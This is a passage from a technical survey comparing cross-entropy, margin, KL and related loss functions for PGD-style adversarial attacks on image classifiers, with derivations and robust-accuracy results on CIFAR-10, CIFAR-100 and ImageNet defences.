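Their remedy lets the squared term change the perturbed logits too, and replaces the weights with ones based on the average prediction for all images of the true class. They tested the changes on CIFAR-100 with an improved version of TRADES, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The original KL loss reached 30.29% and the decoupled form 30.20%, a similar result, as expected, because the two losses have equal gradients. Letting the squared term act on both sides gave 30.42%, a difference too small to mean much. Adding the class averages raised robust accuracy to 31.91% and clean accuracy from 62.69% to 65.76%. The class averages require the true label, so the improved loss, unlike the KL loss, cannot be used on unlabelled images.

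## When do the three losses push in different directions?

A loss affects the direction of an attack only through the weights it gives the classes. The table compares these weights on the earlier three-class example, in which the first class is the true class.

| | Cross-entropy | Margin | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on each class | Its probability, minus 1 for the true class | +1 for the runner-up, −1 for the true class, 0 for the rest | Its current probability minus its probability on the clean image |
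| Size of the gradient | Shrinks as confidence in the true class grows | Constant | Zero at first, larger once the prediction has moved |
| Classes involved | All | Two | All |
| Clean image, logits (3, 1, 0) | (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Perturbed image, logits (2, 1.5, 0) | (−0.426, 0.348, 0.078) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−0.270, 0.234, 0.036) |
| Clean image, logits doubled to (6, 2, 0) | (−0.020, 0.018, 0.002) | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

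Cross-entropy and the margin loss always lower the true class's logit and never lower a wrong class's logit. The KL loss can lower a wrong class's logit because its weights depend on how the prediction has changed from the clean image. Suppose the first class is the true one and the prediction has moved from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.45, 0.2, 0.35). The cross-entropy weights are (−0.55, 0.2, 0.35), the margin weights are (−1, 0, 1), and the KL weights are (−0.15, −0.1, 0.25). The second class's KL weight is negative because its probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, so the KL attack lowers that class too.

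### Cross-entropy as a smoothed margin

Cross-entropy and the margin loss look unrelated, but one is a smoothed version of the other with an extra function around it. Replace the highest wrong logit in the margin with a log-sum-exp over all the wrong logits:

$$s = \log\sum_{i\neq y} e^{z_i} - z_y.$$

Then dividing the softmax denominator by $e^{z_y}$ gives

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log\big(1 + e^{s}\big).$$

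The outer function, softplus, $\log(1+e^s)$, is close to zero when $s$ is very negative and close to $s$ when $s$ is large. For the logits (3, 1, 0), the margin is −2, the smoothed margin is −1.69 and the cross-entropy is 0.17.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, call $s$ the soft logit margin and show that it stays close to the ordinary margin:

$$s - \log(K-1) \;\le\; \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y \;\le\; s.$$

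With ten classes, the two differ by at most 2.2. Ding and colleagues also show that the gradient of cross-entropy equals the gradient of $s$ multiplied by $1-p_y$, the slope of the softplus. This factor shrinks on confident models, but taking the sign of the gradient removes it.

Any difference in direction between cross-entropy and the margin at a given image therefore comes from the smoothing. The gradient of $s$ splits the upward weight among the wrong classes according to the shares $q_i$, the softmax over the wrong logits derived earlier, while the margin's gradient gives all of it to the runner-up. Ding and colleagues preferred the smoothed version for training networks because they found that the margin's gradient fluctuated when the runner-up changed and made no use of the other logits.

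With two classes, the only wrong class has a weight of 1, so the smoothed margin $s$ equals the margin, and PGD takes the same sign steps with cross-entropy as with the CW loss unless the numbers underflow. The KL loss pushes the true class's probability further from its clean value, so it gives the same step when the probability is below that value and the opposite step when it is above.

With more classes, agreement depends on how far the runner-up leads the other wrong classes. If it leads each of them by at least $g$, its share of the upward weight is at least

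$$\frac{1}{1+(K-2)e^{-g}}.$$

With ten classes, if the runner-up's logit leads every other wrong class by 4.3, it gets at least 90% of the weight that cross-entropy puts on wrong classes. With 1,000 classes, the same share requires a lead of 9.1. If the runner-up is only 5 ahead of 998 tied classes, it gets 13% of the weight, and the other 87% goes to classes that are each far from winning.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) found that the two losses usually perform about equally well and attributed this to their close relationship.

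### The scale of the logits changes the direction

Under cross-entropy, multiplying the logits by a constant can change a sign step, because the shares $q_i$ depend exponentially on the gaps between the wrong logits. In the example with 1,000 classes, doubling all the logits leaves the model's decisions unchanged but increases the runner-up's lead from 5 to 10 and its share from 13% to 96%.

A single pixel can show the effect. Suppose that brightening it raises the runner-up's logit at a rate of 1, lowers the third class's logit at a rate of 4 and leaves the true class's logit alone. The margin loss rises at a rate of 1, so the margin attack brightens the pixel. At the logits (3, 1, 0), the smoothed margin changes at a rate of

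$$0.731 \times 1 - 0.269 \times 4 = -0.35,$$

so the cross-entropy attack darkens it. If the logits double to (6, 2, 0), the shares become 0.881 and 0.119. The rate, apart from a factor of 2, is now +0.40, and both attacks brighten the pixel.

If the logits are multiplied by $c$, the smoothed margin divided by $c$ is within $\log(K-1)/c$ of the original margin. As $c$ grows, the direction of the cross-entropy gradient therefore approaches that of the margin gradient. As $c$ approaches zero, the wrong classes' shares become equal, so the attack pushes up all their logits with equal weight.

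### What rescaling does when nothing underflows

This dependence on scale suggests a second reason why MIFPE, the loss that rescales the logits until the top two are 1 apart, works well. Underflow explains its large gain on the network of Atzmon and colleagues, but rescaling also helps on ordinary defences. On a TRADES model, Yu and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 55.21% with cross-entropy and 53.27% with MIFPE. Excluding Atzmon's model, the improvement ranged from 0.45 to 3.18 points on the 14 CIFAR-10 models in their $\ell_\infty$ comparison.

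Underflow cannot explain the result on TRADES because the gaps between the top two logits are far too small to cause it. Yu and Xu found gaps below 1 for another defence, hypersphere embedding. Small gaps seem to be typical of adversarial training. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial examples. In the adversarially trained networks, the most common gap was close to zero and few gaps exceeded five. The ordinary networks had much larger gaps.

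Rounding short of underflow is also an unlikely cause, since higher precision hardly changed the result of plain PGD on a TRADES model. The only other way rescaling can change the direction of a step is through the shares $q_i$, so essentially the whole improvement on the TRADES model must come from changed shares. On Atzmon's network, the logits are so large that cross-entropy in exact arithmetic would give nearly all the weight to the runner-up and take almost the same steps as the margin loss. The margin loss and MIFPE gave nearly equal results there, so changed shares contributed almost nothing to the 39-point gain.

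MIFPE divides the logits by the current gap between the true class and the runner-up, which shrinks them while the gap is above 1 and enlarges them once it is below 1. The attack therefore raises several classes at first and concentrates on the runner-up near the boundary. At the logits (8, 2, 1), plain cross-entropy gives the runner-up 73% of the upward weight and MIFPE gives it 54%. At (1.1, 1, 0.5), close to the boundary, the shares are 62% and 99%. This could explain why Yu and Xu saw plain cross-entropy bring the true class's lead almost to zero on some images and then stall, since much of each step still went into raising classes that could not win. Early spreading may also help, because the margin loss, which concentrates on the runner-up from the first step, gave 53.94% on the TRADES model, between the results for plain cross-entropy and MIFPE.

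Yu and Xu argue that a loss gets stronger when it uses more of the logits. To test this, they scaled up the logits until the probability of every class below a chosen rank underflowed, and found that the attack improved as more classes remained. But they kept each extra class by reducing the scale, and the probability of that class is close to the smallest number the format can hold, which is too small to change the sign of almost any pixel's gradient. The smaller scale therefore explains the improvement better than the extra classes do.

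### A higher loss without a mistake

The losses can also disagree about which perturbed image is the worst. Compare two predictions that an attack might reach, with the first class true:

| Prediction | Correct? | CE loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | Yes | 0.92 | −0.29 |
| (0.45, 0.55, 0) | No | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, so it favours the first row, where the model is still right, while the margin loss favours the second. The KL loss also favours the first row if the clean prediction was confident. For a clean prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the KL loss is 0.81 in the first row and 0.75 in the second, where the third probability is set to 0.001 to keep the divergence finite.

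When the cross-entropy is between $\log 2$ and $\log K$, it does not determine whether the prediction is correct. Below $\log 2$, the true class has a probability above one half, so the prediction is correct. Above $\log K$, the true class has a probability below $1/K$, so another class must be more likely and the prediction is wrong. Between these thresholds, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. If it all lies with one other class, the model predicts that class, but if it is spread evenly, the model predicts the true class.

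With two classes, the thresholds coincide. With ten, they are 0.69 and 2.30, which correspond to true-class probabilities of 50% and 10%. With 1,000, the upper threshold is 6.91. Robey and colleagues show how large the mismatch can be by comparing two predictions. The first is nearly uniform, with the true class just ahead. The second splits almost all the probability between two classes, with the wrong one just ahead. As the number of classes increases, the cross-entropy of the first prediction grows without limit, while that of the second stays near 0.69.

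These are comparisons between predictions, and a real network might never offer the attacker such a choice. Robey and colleagues therefore also construct a classifier on which the choice arises. It has two inputs and three classes, and its logits are

$$z = (-x_2,\; -x_1,\; x_1).$$

The clean input is (0, −1), so the logits are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is the true class. The attacker can move the input by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 0.8. Raising $x_2$ lowers the true class's logit. Moving $x_1$ in either direction raises one wrong class's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount.

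| Attack maximises | Perturbation | Logits | CE loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | −0.20 |
| Margin | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | 0.13 |

At the clean input, the two wrong classes have equal weights under cross-entropy, so their effects on $x_1$ cancel and the attack raises only $x_2$. It uses the whole budget, and the model still classifies the input correctly. Random restarts would not help, because the attack has already reached the only local maximum within the budget. The margin attack targets one of the wrong classes, moves diagonally and succeeds.

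Doubling the logits leaves the model's decisions unchanged but moves the cross-entropy maximum to about (0.48, 0.64), or its mirror image, where the model misclassifies the input. No rounding is involved, so the shift is due to scale alone.

The example also depends on which norm defines the budget. In the $\ell_2$ norm, a change to $x_1$ leaves less room for a change to $x_2$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.8, the attacker could change both by 0.8, and even the original cross-entropy maximum would be an adversarial example. In a deep network, the same conflict can arise under either norm because a single pixel usually affects many logits.

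### One attack for each wrong class

Robey and colleagues prove that the margin does not have this fault. They consider the largest value of $z_j - z_y$ over all wrong classes $j$ and all perturbations within the budget. If it is positive, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. Their attack, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), therefore maximises $z_j - z_y$ separately for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents the same attack and counterexample.

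The guarantee applies to an exact maximum, which gradient ascent may not find. In a one-dimensional example from Gowal and colleagues, moving right raises the score of a wrong class that never overtakes the true class within the budget, while moving left raises the score of another wrong class that does. An attack on the ordinary margin loss follows whichever wrong class scores higher at its random starting point. It fails from half of the starting points, so it succeeds 75% of the time with two restarts. An attack that targets each wrong class in a separate run always succeeds in this example.

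Gowal and colleagues repeated the comparison on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two restarts, the ordinary margin attack found an adversarial example 96.16% of the time when one existed. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the wrong classes could win, which is the harder and more realistic case for a good classifier. Running the attack once for each wrong class always found one. In a linear model, unlike a deep network, each difference $z_j - z_y$ is linear in the input, so gradient ascent on it cannot get stuck, whereas both the ordinary margin and cross-entropy can have several local maxima.

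BETA also works well on trained networks. On nine leading CIFAR-10 defences, 30 steps per class brought robust accuracy to within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack's result, in about a fifth of the time. However, Auto-PGD with separate targets did as well or marginally better on all nine with the same number of steps. That attack uses the targeted DLR loss, so most of BETA's strength probably comes from attacking each class separately rather than from its formula. Attacking every class takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, unless the attacker tries only the leading classes.

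The result for BETA is compatible with the theorem of Le and colleagues, under which the margin loss can rank models wrongly, because the two concern different uses of the loss. For one image, the sign of the margin determines whether the model errs, but averaging over images can hide how many errors it makes. Suppose one model is right on all of 100 attacked images by a margin of 0.01, while another is wrong on 99 of them by 0.001 and right on the last by 100. The average margin loss is −0.01 for the first model and about −1 for the second, so the second ranks as more robust even though it is almost always wrong. Le and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for cross-entropy, the margin and DLR. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy ranks in the opposite order to robust error. Evaluators should therefore use the loss to search for errors, but compare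 models by the number of errors found.

### Spreading in an attack without gradients

An experiment in *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) isolates the effect of smoothing more cleanly than most white-box comparisons. The paper studies Square Attack, which changes random square patches of an image and keeps a change if the loss improves. The attack uses the model's outputs and never computes a gradient. Since it only checks whether one loss value is better than another, the softplus in cross-entropy makes no difference, apart from rounding. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin therefore changes only whether the loss combines all the wrong classes or uses the highest-scoring one.

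The experiments used an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and up to 15,000 queries per image. In one version, the attack briefly used untargeted cross-entropy, then took the highest-scoring wrong class as its fixed target.

| Loss | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 85.0% | 2,601 |
| Cross-entropy, target fixed early | 98.0% | 1,791 |
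| Margin, untargeted | 98.7% | 1,453 |
| Margin, target fixed early | 98.7% | 1,583 |

Fixing a target removed nearly all of cross-entropy's disadvantage but did not help the margin loss, which already tracks the leading wrong class. This is the expected result if spreading caused the disadvantage. The comparison is not perfectly matched. The margin runs probably did not use the 100 images that Tariolle and Yger describe, since 98.7% of 100 is not a whole number.

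Fixing a target class can help or hurt the cross-entropy attack, depending on the class. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack's success rate was 81% without a fixed target and 53% with a random wrong class as the target. It rose to 96% when the target was the runner-up class on the clean image, and to 99% when the target was the leading wrong class after five queries.

SimBA, another query attack, changes one frequency component of the image at a time to lower the true class's probability. Tariolle and Yger measured the difference in direction by comparing its untargeted perturbations with those of an attack aimed from the start at the class the untargeted attack eventually reached. After 500 iterations, the two sets of perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.17, so they were nearly perpendicular. When the attack instead fixed a target after about seven iterations, the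 similarity was 0.87.

All of this evidence comes from ordinary networks with 1,000 classes, where cross-entropy can spread its weight over many classes. On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, fixing a target made no significant difference for either attack. For most images, the attacks either succeeded within 100 queries or still had not succeeded when the queries ran out, so a better direction could have changed few results. But Tariolle and Yger used only 50 images for these networks, so an improvement of two or three percentage points, the size that MIFPE achieves on CIFAR-10 defences, would have been a single image.

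## Which loss finds the most adversarial examples?

In most tests that change only the loss, the Carlini-Wagner (margin) loss finds more adversarial examples than cross-entropy. On leading CIFAR-10 defences the difference is about two percentage points of robust accuracy. It is larger on CIFAR-100 and nearly vanishes on ImageNet, and on some older models cross-entropy finds more. Attacks that switch from one loss to the other, or that target each wrong class separately, beat both losses. Hardly anyone has tested the KL loss as an attack.

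### A large average gap from a few models

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with three losses on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, using 100 steps and five restarts each time. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. With the best of their ordinary PGD settings, the averages were 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47%. Replacing cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy much more than improving the optimiser did.

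Three models account for about three quarters of the average 4.5-point gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss. On a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, robust accuracy was 85.58% with cross-entropy and below 0.2% with the margin loss. The figures were 78.94% and about 40% on a network by Atzmon and colleagues, and 23.83% and 0% on an MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues. Without these three, the average gap is 1.2 points, and the median over all 43 models is less than half a point. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on at least 14 models, including the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, where robust accuracy was 44.56% with cross-entropy and about 45.6% with the margin loss. The average gap therefore mostly reflects how many defences in the sample happen to make cross-entropy ineffective.

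DLR's lead over the margin loss also comes from a few models. With Auto-PGD, DLR was more than ten points stronger on the adversarial interpolation model and on two networks from bilateral adversarial training, all of which have the imbalanced gradients described earlier. On more ordinary defences, the margin loss was usually stronger, by up to a point.

Croce and Hein found only small differences between the losses in the $\ell_2$ norm. In their tables, cross-entropy is ahead of the margin loss by 0.2 to 0.5 points on four of five CIFAR-10 models.

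Cross-entropy also did better than DLR in all nine of their tests on randomised defences, which add noise or another random element to the classifier. Its lead ranged from 0.6 to 5.4 points. Because the output can change from run to run, a wrong class that narrowly wins in one run may lose in the next, so the attacker needs it to win by a wider margin. Croce and Hein point out that maximising cross-entropy minimises confidence in the true class, which helps here. They did not run the plain margin loss on these defences.

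### A hundred steps of PGD on the same models

Yu and colleagues give the cleanest comparison on individual defences. They ran 100 steps of PGD with momentum and no restarts, decreased the step size from twice the budget to zero, and kept the strongest example from each run. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 8/255. The last two rows are CIFAR-100 models and the others are CIFAR-10. YOPO is a faster approximation to adversarial training.

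| Defence | CE | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovering limits (WRN-70-16) | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.96 | 65.87 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18 | 60.51 | 60.60 | 60.10 | 60.04 |
| Pre-training | 57.07 | 56.27 | 57.07 | 55.12 | 54.92 |
| YOPO | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.08 | 44.83 |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
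| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 39.76 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 33.09 | 30.74 | 31.13 | 29.32 | 28.86 |
| Progressive hardening | 26.18 | 26.69 | 27.26 | 25.24 | 24.57 |

The margin loss found more adversarial examples than cross-entropy on 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models. On 11 of them it led by 0.8 to 2.7 points. On the other, the network of Atzmon and colleagues, it led by 39 points because of underflow. Cross-entropy found more on the models trained with MMA and YOPO, by about one point each, and very slightly more on the one trained with fast adversarial training. It also found more on all five MNIST models, by at most 0.24 points.

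The YOPO result is probably not noise, since Croce and Hein measured almost the same advantage using Auto-PGD with restarts. Nobody has explained it. The scale of the logits may contribute. When a model has larger gaps between its wrong-class logits, cross-entropy concentrates on the runner-up, which removes its main disadvantage. That would explain a tie, but cross-entropy can only do better if raising several classes' logits at once sometimes helps.

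Results on MMA-trained models show that a small difference between two losses can matter much less than the adversarial examples both miss. On this model, cross-entropy and the margin give robust accuracies one point apart, but both are about eight or nine points higher than AutoAttack's. On another MMA-trained model, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 50.26% with untargeted DLR and 41.74% when they ran DLR against nine target classes in turn.

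### From two classes to a thousand

With two classes, as noted earlier, sign-based PGD should give the same result under either loss. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) tested this on two classifiers that detect attacks on power systems. With either loss, macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes, fell to 0.033 for a quantum support vector machine and 0.401 for a conventional one.

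Only underflow can make the losses give different results in that case. This may have happened in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), where Auto-PGD with cross-entropy could not bring one model to 0% accuracy, even after extensive tuning and with a budget that covered the full range of pixel values. The experimenters switched to what they call a modified DLR loss, which has no denominator and is therefore just the margin. Ordinary DLR needs three classes, so the missing denominator suggests that they had only two.

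Xie and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 29 of the most robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard, using a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table averages their results and shows how many percentage points higher the measured robust accuracy was with each loss than with AutoAttack, so a smaller number means a stronger attack. The last column is the probability margin $p_r - p_y$, the loss they propose.

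| | Models | CE | Margin | DLR | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The ImageNet row omits an eleventh model, listed as "Mixing", on which the cross-entropy estimate was 9.2 points too high and the margin estimate 1.5 points too high. Including it would raise the margin's average lead on ImageNet from 0.4 to 1.0 points and hide how close the two losses are on the other ten models. Cross-entropy did better than the margin on three of the eleven models under PGD and on six under Auto-PGD, but always by less than half a point.

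This is surprising because cross-entropy divides its upward weight among all the wrong classes, so it would be expected to do worst on ImageNet, which has 999 of them. The table suggests that the result is mostly due to the margin loss, whose error nearly doubles between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

A likely reason is that many ImageNet classes resemble one another. For a photograph of a terrier, dozens of other dog breeds are plausible wrong answers, and the one with the highest initial logit may not be the one the attacker can reach within the budget. The margin loss gives all its upward weight to that class until another overtakes it. Cross-entropy spreads its upward weight over all the wrong classes, including those that have no chance of winning. On these models, the two faults seem to weaken the attack about equally. The probability margin, which lies between the two losses, was at least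 1.3 points stronger than either on nearly all the ImageNet models, which is consistent with this explanation. A direct test would count how often the class that finally wins differs from the initial runner-up, but nobody seems to have published one. The smaller budget on ImageNet may also matter.

The results of Tariolle and Yger's query attacks are at least compatible with this. Spreading hurt cross-entropy on an ordinary ImageNet network but did not measurably hurt it on adversarially trained ones.

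In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel of an image, so one perturbation has to fool thousands of predictions at once. The attack usually adds up their losses before taking the sign of the gradient, so the factor $1-p_y$, which differs from pixel to pixel, no longer cancels. According to *TsallisPGD* (2026), cross-entropy concentrates the gradient on pixels whose true class already has a low probability, and is poor at changing confident predictions. The paper replaces it with a bounded loss that lets the attacker choose the confidence level at which the gradient peaks.

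### The probability margin

The tiny gradients that ruined the probability margin in Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distance attack do not matter to PGD, where only the direction counts. To find the direction, note that the derivative of $p_k$ with respect to $z_i$ is $p_k(\mathbf{1}[i=k]-p_i)$. Writing $m = p_y - p_r$ for the true class's lead in probability, subtraction gives these weights:

$$\frac{\partial (p_r-p_y)}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_r(1+m) & i=r,\\ -p_y(1-m) & i=y,\\ p_i\,m & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

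Under cross-entropy, another wrong class $i$ has $p_i/p_r$ times the weight of the runner-up. Here it has

$$\frac{p_i}{p_r}\cdot\frac{m}{1+m}$$

times that weight. Since $m$ is less than 1, the extra factor is always below one half, and it shrinks to zero at the boundary.

Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.4, the runner-up has 0.1, and the other 998 classes share 0.5. Cross-entropy gives the runner-up 17% of the upward weight, the probability margin gives it 46%, and the logit margin gives it 100%. If the attack then reaches probabilities of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.45, the shares become 36%, 92% and 100%. The probability-margin attack therefore starts as a compromise between the two older losses and becomes almost a pure logit-margin attack. Once the model misclassifies the input, $m$ is negative and the loss lowers the logits of the remaining classes.

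The probability margin was stronger than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on all 29 models, by 0.03 to 1.56 points over the best of the three. The average gain on ImageNet was about 1.2 points. However, in another table from Xie and colleagues, MIFPE was stronger than the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models under the same plain PGD. On a large ImageNet transformer, for example, robust accuracy was 57.97% with the probability margin and 57.58% with MIFPE. The exception was again the ImageNet "Mixing" model, where robust accuracy was 62.53% with MIFPE and 59.20% with the probability margin.

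The attack that Xie and colleagues recommend adds a first stage, borrowed from margin decomposition, that uses only one term of the loss. On odd-numbered restarts that term is $-p_y$. Its gradient is $p_y$ times the gradient of cross-entropy, so with sign steps it gives the same updates as cross-entropy. Their algorithm numbers restarts from one, so a single run is odd-numbered and consists of 25 steps of cross-entropy followed by 75 steps of the probability margin.

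This attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model, in about 3% of the time on CIFAR-10. Margin decomposition itself was up to 0.55 points weaker. Adding targeted Auto-PGD brought robust accuracy below AutoAttack's on all 29 models, but only by 0.02 to 0.15 points. Even a combination of 17 attacks lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points beyond AutoAttack on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models, and by 0.99 points on the tenth. On models of this kind, a better loss can find few adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses, and the main advantage of new losses is that they need less computation.

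### One run for each wrong class

AutoAttack gets most of its strength from targeted runs. Its four parts are:

- Auto-PGD on untargeted cross-entropy, run once.
- Auto-PGD on targeted DLR, run against nine target classes in turn.
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack, also run against nine targets.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Each run of the first three attacks takes 100 steps. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% on ImageNet.

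Croce and Hein chose targeted DLR after comparing it with the untargeted version. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 models, usually by one to four points. The biggest difference was on the sensible adversarial training model, where robust accuracy was 35.93% under the targeted attack and 48.41% under the untargeted one. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack, which took 900 steps over nine targets, while the untargeted attack took 500 over five restarts. Still, extra restarts seldom lower robust accuracy by more than about a point. On MNIST the untargeted attack was better on six of nine models, but Square Attack beat both on nearly all of them.

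Targeted DLR was also the least likely of the ensemble's four attacks to fail badly. On its worst model, it was less than 12 points behind the best of the four, compared with 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy. Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy in the ensemble because it is widely used and did best on randomised defences. Neither of the ensemble's Auto-PGD attacks uses the plain margin loss or KL.

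A targeted attack must make one particular wrong class score higher than every other class, not only the true one. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas et al., 2022) tested targeted Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses. The margin loss did best on six of seven CIFAR-10 models and on the one ImageNet model. When it failed, it typically alternated between lowering rival classes. In one run with class 7 as the target, each time the attack lowered class 8 or 9, the other became the top class, so the target never got ahead.

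This was common. When Lin and colleagues attacked an MMA network, the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times, for some budget, on 226 of 512 images. Their remedy is to push down every class that stands above the target $t$ at once, by minimising

$$\sum_i \max(0,\ z_i - z_t),$$

to which they add a tiny constant to handle ties. Auto-PGD found between 0.5% and 12.3% more adversarial examples with this loss than with the others, depending on the model and dataset. The targeted runs in AutoAttack do not have the same trouble. They compare the target only with the true class, and they succeed if any wrong class wins.

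### Cross-entropy first, the margin later

Running a separate attack for each class takes a lot of computation. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos proposed changing the loss partway through a single run, which gives some of the benefit with less computation.

They motivate it with a linear classifier on which the margin fails and cross-entropy succeeds, the reverse of Robey's counterexample. It has two inputs and the logits

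$$z = (0.3x_1 - 0.3x_2,\;\; x_1 - 0.01x_2,\;\; -0.25x_1 + 0.75x_2).$$

The clean input is (−0.45, −0.8) and the first class is the true one. With the paper's $\ell_2$ budget of 0.4, no perturbation causes a misclassification, so the printed numbers must contain an error. A budget of 0.6 does produce the behaviour the paper describes. The second class starts slightly ahead of the third, so the margin attack moves towards the second class, uses its whole budget and stops 0.09 short of the boundary. Cross-entropy gives the two wrong classes almost equal weight at first, moves in a direction that favours the third, and ends with the third class 0.07 ahead of the true one.

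The main test covered 25 models, with 15 on CIFAR-10, six on CIFAR-100 and four on ImageNet. Every attack started at the clean image and took 100 steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget, without restarts. Fifty steps of cross-entropy followed by fifty of the margin loss beat 100 steps of either loss alone on all 25 models. The average gain over the better single loss was 1.05 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Replacing the margin loss with DLR had almost no effect, presumably because the two are so similar.

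Antoniou and colleagues also ran the two fifty-step attacks separately, each from the clean image, and counted an image as broken if either succeeded. On CIFAR-10, this broke an average of 0.77 points more images than the better single loss, about three quarters of the gain from switching. Most of the gain from switching therefore comes from the two losses breaking different images, and the rest comes from starting the second loss where the first one stopped. A fixed weighted sum of the losses was less reliable. It beat the better single loss by at most 0.84 points, and on one model it was more than three points worse.

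The order of the losses also matters. On all 15 CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy followed by the margin loss was stronger than the reverse, by 0.4 points on average. But the reverse order still beat both single losses, so part of the gain comes from switching losses, regardless of order.

Antoniou and colleagues suggest that margin decomposition may work for the same reason, and that imbalanced gradients may explain little of its success. With the same step sizes, a sequence of cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses beat margin decomposition on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models, by 0.15 points on average. However, none of these models was among the four with the most imbalanced gradients, which are the ones needed to test the imbalanced-gradient explanation. Xie and colleagues later tried the switching attack on their own 29 models, and under plain PGD it was stronger than the probability margin on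 28.

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity showed that far fewer than fifty steps of cross-entropy are enough. They used cross-entropy only for the one gradient that Auto-PGD computes before its main loop, and DLR for everything after it. These are the robust accuracies (%) for four networks with the WRN-28-10 architecture, attacked with 100 steps. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

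| Auto-PGD loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE throughout | 70.28 | 44.06 | 68.27 | 37.43 |
| DLR, then CE | 69.55 | 43.01 | 67.51 | 36.45 |
| DLR throughout | 68.23 | 39.59 | 66.21 | 32.52 |
| CE, then DLR | 67.67 | 39.00 | 65.11 | 31.44 |
| Extra starting steps, then DLR | 67.44 | 38.94 | 64.72 | 31.40 |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29 | 38.81 | 64.02 | 31.28 |

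On CIFAR-10, the attack combining cross-entropy and DLR took 276 seconds, while the targeted attack took 1,938 seconds, seven times as long. The combined attack closed more than half of the gap between untargeted and targeted DLR. It improved on plain DLR by 0.2 to 1.1 points on all 12 models tested.

The first of Auto-PGD's hundred gradients matters so much because the first step is unusually large, at twice the perturbation budget. A sign step of that size moves every pixel to one end or the other of its allowed range, wherever it started. The first gradient therefore determines the corner of the allowed region from which the search continues.

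There may be a second cause. Auto-PGD stores the point with the highest loss so far and returns to it whenever it halves the step size. Al-Najjar and Jelasity say they left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Cross-entropy is always positive, while DLR is never above zero on a correctly classified image. If the program compares the initial cross-entropy value with later DLR values, no later point can count as an improvement until the attack succeeds, and each halving sends the search back to its start. Those accidental restarts might also help. Re-evaluating the starting point with DLR before the main loop would show whether they do.

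The fifth row of the table adds a few steps before DLR takes over. These steps maximise targeted DLR with its sign reversed, with the tenth-ranked class as the target $t$. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the image away from that class. The formula does more than that. With the true class on top, the quantity to maximise is

$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_y - \tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

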